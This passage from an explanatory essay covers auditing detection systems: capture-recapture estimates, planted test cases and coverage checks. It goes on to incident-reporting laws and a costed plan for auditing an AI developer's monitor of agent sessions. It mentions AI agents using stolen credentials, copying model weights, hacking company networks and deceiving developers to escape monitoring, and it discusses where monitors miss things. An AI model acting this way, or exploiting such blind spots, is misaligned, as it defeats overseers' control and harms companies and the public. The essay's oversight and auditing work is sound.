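The calculation assumes that B is no more likely to detect an event because A detected it. If the two share blind spots, the method underestimates how many events they both missed, which is a dangerous error. The table shows the effect when there are actually 60 events and shared blind spots raise the number detected by both from 20 to 25.

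| | Independent detectors | Shared blind spots |
|---|---|---|
| Found by A | 40 | 40 |
| Found by B | 30 | 30 |
| Found by both | 20 | 25 |
| Estimated total | 60 | 48 |
| Estimated misses | 10 | 3 |
| Actual misses | 10 | 15 |

The actual number of misses rises by half, while the estimate falls by more than two thirds. If the two detectors were identical, the estimate would be zero. The method therefore estimates the fewest misses when the second detector adds least, so it is a poor way to check one language model against another that reads the same news.

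Health agencies have long used capture-recapture to check disease reporting. *Two-Source Capture-Recapture Method to Estimate the Incidence of Acute Flaccid Paralysis* examined sudden limb weakness in children, which doctors monitor because it can be a sign of polio. A comparison with hospital records in Italy's Marche region suggested that routine telephone surveillance had found only 14% of cases. If both sources tended to miss the same cases, the true figure was even lower.

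Two sources can overlap simply because the same people report to both. In *Legionnaires’ disease*, a Belgian study, the microbiologists who supplied the second list were also required to report cases to the authority that kept the first. The study acknowledges that this could make reporting look more complete than it was. Missed matches have the opposite effect. If the auditor fails to notice that two differently worded entries describe one event, the measured overlap falls and the estimated number of misses rises.

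A third source can reveal some dependence between the first two. Suppose source C finds 24 events, of which A also found 16 and B also found 12. If A and B were independent, they would share about eight of those events. If they share 11, they are probably finding the same easy cases. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three sources for this reason, but identifies only one study that did. Even three sources can't reveal a kind of case that all of them miss. For example, a hospital database, a laboratory register and a news scanner will all miss patients who never see a doctor and never appear in the news.

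The estimate is also unstable when the numbers are small. In the first example, an overlap of 17 would give a total of 71 and an overlap of 23 would give 52, and the overlap can easily vary that much by chance. I would treat the result as a rough minimum when both detectors are likely to find the same conspicuous events.

### Planting test cases

An auditor can measure a system's recall by planting invented cases in the material it screens and counting how many it reports. Airport security services do this when they project images of fake weapons onto X-rays of real bags. If a system reports 40 of 50 planted cases, its estimated recall on cases of that kind is 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 67% to 89%. The test can cover human reviewers as well as software, and it works even when real events are extremely rare.

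Planted cases are only useful if they resemble real ones. One way to create them is to alter past reports. An auditor could take an article about a known outbreak, change the place and date, remove the name of the disease and translate the text into Hausa. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari describe two ways to score such variants: the average share of variants that the system misses, and the share of original reports with at least one missed variant. The second is stricter. If each variant had an independent 5% chance of being missed, 23% of reports with five variants would have at least one miss.

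Either score applies only to the kinds of alteration the auditor chose. A scanner that handles misspellings and translations may still miss a danger that nobody thought to test for. Similarly, auditing agents may find planted flaws in AI models more easily than natural ones.

A convincing fake can also cause real harm. If an officer phones a health ministry about an invented cholera outbreak, the call could start a rumour or divert staff from a real one. Several precautions reduce this risk:

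- Two people outside the monitoring team keep a list of every planted case and follow what happens to it.
- They stop the exercise before anyone contacts an outside organisation, unless that organisation has agreed to take part.
- The software that sends warnings checks each one against the list and blocks any match.
- The auditor suspends the test during a real emergency.
- Afterwards, the auditor tells the reviewers which cases were fake and deletes them from every archive and shared feed.

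The last step matters because a fake report could otherwise return through another outbreak service and look like independent confirmation.

For the same reason, an auditor shouldn't publish invented news on real websites. Auditors therefore usually add planted cases after the collection step, so they need a separate check of whether the system would have collected them.

### Checking sources and coverage

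The simplest check on collection is whether each source still works. At the Robert Koch Institute, 16 sources listed as active had supplied no articles for months. Software can catch this by comparing the time since a source's last article with the usual gap between its articles. If articles arrive at random, a source that normally supplies one a month has only about a 5% chance of supplying none for three months. For a newspaper that normally supplies five a day, a single day without any is suspicious. An auditor can then open the source's website and see whether it has published anything the system missed.

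An auditor can look for missing sources by counting the articles the system collects for each country and language, and comparing the counts with population or the number of local news outlets. A low count may only mean that little happened, so the auditor should then take, say, 20 past events from local health records and check whether the system collected any report of each.

A system can have high overall recall and still cover some places poorly. Suppose it finds 95% of 900 events reported in major languages and 30% of 100 events reported in other languages. Its overall recall is 88.5%, but it misses most events in the places where local authorities may also be least likely to issue a warning.

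Organisations may not regard this check as a priority. Martín-Sánchez and colleagues defined geographical coverage for their evaluation as the share of signals from each world region that the system detected. The institute's officers rated this and the other possible measures by relevance, and the evaluation used the top seven, which did not include geographical coverage.

### Independent lists and sealed predictions

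An auditor can test the whole system, from collection to the final warning, against a list of events compiled by other people. The compilers should use different sources from the system's and write down what counts as an event before they see any alerts. The auditor then traces each event the system missed through its records. Of ten misses, for example, four might never have entered the system, three might have failed the filter, two might have ranked too low for anyone to read, and one might have been wrongly dismissed by a reviewer. These failures need different remedies, and a single recall figure would not distinguish between them.

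The list of events has to fit the system's purpose, so the auditor should have someone judge each event's relevance without knowing whether the system reported it. Otherwise, the operator can excuse almost any miss by calling the event irrelevant afterwards.

For horizon scanning, the independent list may not exist for years, so the operator has to preserve the system's predictions until then. It can give them to an outside body or publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from the file. The code doesn't reveal the predictions, but changing one word in the file would change the code, so anyone with the file can later check that the predictions are the original ones. The record should include the items the system ranked low as well as its main warnings, so that auditors can tell whether the system had collected a danger but underrated it.

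Sealing proves only that a file existed on a certain date. An operator could seal 20 lists and reveal only the one that turned out best. An outside body can prevent this by registering every list, as can a rule requiring the operator to open them all. Urgent warnings should still go to the people who can act on them, with the sealed copy serving only as a record.

### Lists that AI developers do not control

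An auditor of an AI developer's monitor needs a list of incidents that were found without it. Reports from people outside the company are more useful for this than the reports of some incidents that laws now require developers to send to governments. If a developer discovers most incidents through its monitor, the government's list will contain nearly the same cases, and the monitor will appear to miss almost nothing.

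California's SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody could soon die or be badly hurt. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to the law firm McGuireWoods (2025).

California's AI safety law, SB 53, defines an incident narrowly. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), theft of a model or loss of control over it counts if it causes death or injury, and so does harm from a catastrophic risk. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside tests designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An AI agent can break into a company's computers without meeting any of these conditions. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that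 the law did not cover OpenAI's 2026 hack. OpenAI had opposed SB 53 but asked California to strengthen it after the hack, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

The reports go to California's Office of Emergency Services. They must include the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved the developer's internal use of a model, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack. The list omits how the developer discovered the incident, which an auditor would need to know to tell whether the monitor caught it. The public can't obtain the reports through records requests. From 2027 the office will publish a yearly summary with anonymous, combined figures, which will be too general to match against a particular company's alerts.

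Secrecy also makes missing reports hard to notice. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had not published risk assessments it had committed to (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*). The group could make this allegation because the assessments were supposed to be public. Nobody outside the company and the government could notice that a confidential incident report was missing.

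California also lets members of the public submit confidential reports through Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page, and this is probably the most useful part of the state's system for an auditor. A company that finds an AI agent in its network can report it without waiting for the developer, but it may not know whose model the agent used.

The European Union's AI Act has two reporting duties, only one of which is fully in effect. Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones, must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* notes that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, which should make companies somewhat more willing to file one.

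The other duty covers high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring or medical devices. Providers will have to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, an incident is serious if it leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. This duty will apply from 2 December 2027 for some systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*. Both kinds of report go to authorities rather than to a public register.

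| List | Who adds cases | Who can see them | Likely overlap with the developer's monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU reports on general-purpose models | Developers | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | High |
| California reports from developers | Developers | State officials, with yearly totals for the public from 2027 | High |
| California reports from the public | Anyone | State officials | Low |
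| Whistleblowers' reports | Employees | Whoever receives them | Medium |
| Outside evaluations | Evaluators with access | Depends on the agreement with the developer | Low to medium |
| Victims' own accounts | Affected people and organisations | Often everyone | Low |

Whistleblowers can reveal incidents that a monitor missed, as well as those it caught but managers ignored. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers, but *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The protections centre on employees whose work involves assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, so an engineer in another department who notices a problem may not qualify.

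Outside evaluators can test the monitor, as METR did at OpenAI, but they usually depend on the developer for access. New York and Illinois have passed laws that include incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

Federal legislation could give auditors better access. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three major proposals that were before Congress or in draft early that month, none of which had become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and set up evaluations of advanced models, without overriding stronger state laws. The draft SAFE AI Act would improve access the most, because it would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm outsiders, which would give victims a reason to report incidents and investigate who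 caused them.

### A plan for auditing a developer's monitor

A hypothetical developer's AI agents carry out a million sessions of internal work a month. A monitor flags 2,000 of them, and staff confirm that 40 of those involved serious misbehaviour, such as using stolen credentials. An outside auditor wants to know what the monitor missed among the other 998,000. Internal sessions are a good place to start because they contain little private information about customers.

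The auditor needs a list of every session, with the monitor's score for each, and must draw the samples itself. It should compare the list with records of computing use, since a session missing from it will still have used processors. It also needs the history of changes to the monitor's rules and threshold. The developer would have to keep complete logs for at least six months. The auditor could read the logs on the developer's premises to protect trade secrets.

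| Part of the audit | Sessions | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of rejected sessions | 3,000 | Detect widespread failure |
| Rejected sessions just below the threshold | 1,000 | Find near misses |
| Rejected sessions with risky access, whatever their score | 1,000 | Find blind spots |
| Confirmed misbehaviour, mixed in unannounced | 100 | Measure the reviewers' own recall |
| Staged misbehaviour of ten kinds | 200 | Measure the monitor's recall on known dangers |

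If the random sample of 3,000 sessions contains no serious misbehaviour, the monitor could still have missed up to about 1,000 sessions with serious misbehaviour that month, so this result can't show that the monitor works well. But the sample can show that the monitor works badly, since two serious cases in it would suggest about 670 misses a month, compared with the 40 cases the developer knew about.

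The staged sessions give a more precise estimate of recall, but only for staged cases. If the monitor flags 180 of the 200, its recall on them is probably between 85% and 93%. The estimates for each kind of staged case are less certain. Even if the monitor catches all 20 staged attempts to copy a model's weights, it could still miss up to 14% of similar attempts. The auditor should run these sessions on isolated computers, with invented credentials, so that they can't lead to a real theft.

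The auditor would also collect a year of reports from victims, employees and outside evaluators, and check whether the monitor had flagged each incident. There may be only five or ten incidents, too few to estimate recall reliably, but each miss would be a real failure on a case the developer did not select.

Reading 5,100 sessions at 15 minutes each would take 1,275 hours. Building and checking the staged sessions might take another 800. At $150 an hour, the total is about $310,000. An AI model could do the first reading for much less, but people should then read a random sample of the sessions it didn't flag, because it may miss the same things the monitor does.

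Before the audit starts, the developer and auditor should agree on a publication date and the report's contents. The report should give the result of each part separately, with the number of misses, the kind of misbehaviour and the step at which the monitor or its reviewers failed. For up to 90 days, while the developer repairs the fault, the auditor could withhold details that would help an attacker. The developer could correct factual errors and attach a reply, but not remove a finding. After a repair, the auditor would draw a new sample.

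The developer should pay for the audit, since it is part of the cost of operating its agents safely, but shouldn't choose the auditor. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), for example, the European Commission assigns certain assessments of high-risk systems to approved testing bodies, and the provider pays them directly. The AI Office can also appoint independent auditors to help it supervise some AI systems, and can order companies to give access and keep data. It can recover its costs from a company only in cases of non-compliance, so public money has to cover the audits that find nothing wrong.

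A yearly levy on all large developers would avoid that problem. A regulator could use the money to appoint auditors for fixed terms and pay them the same fee whether they found 600 misses or none.
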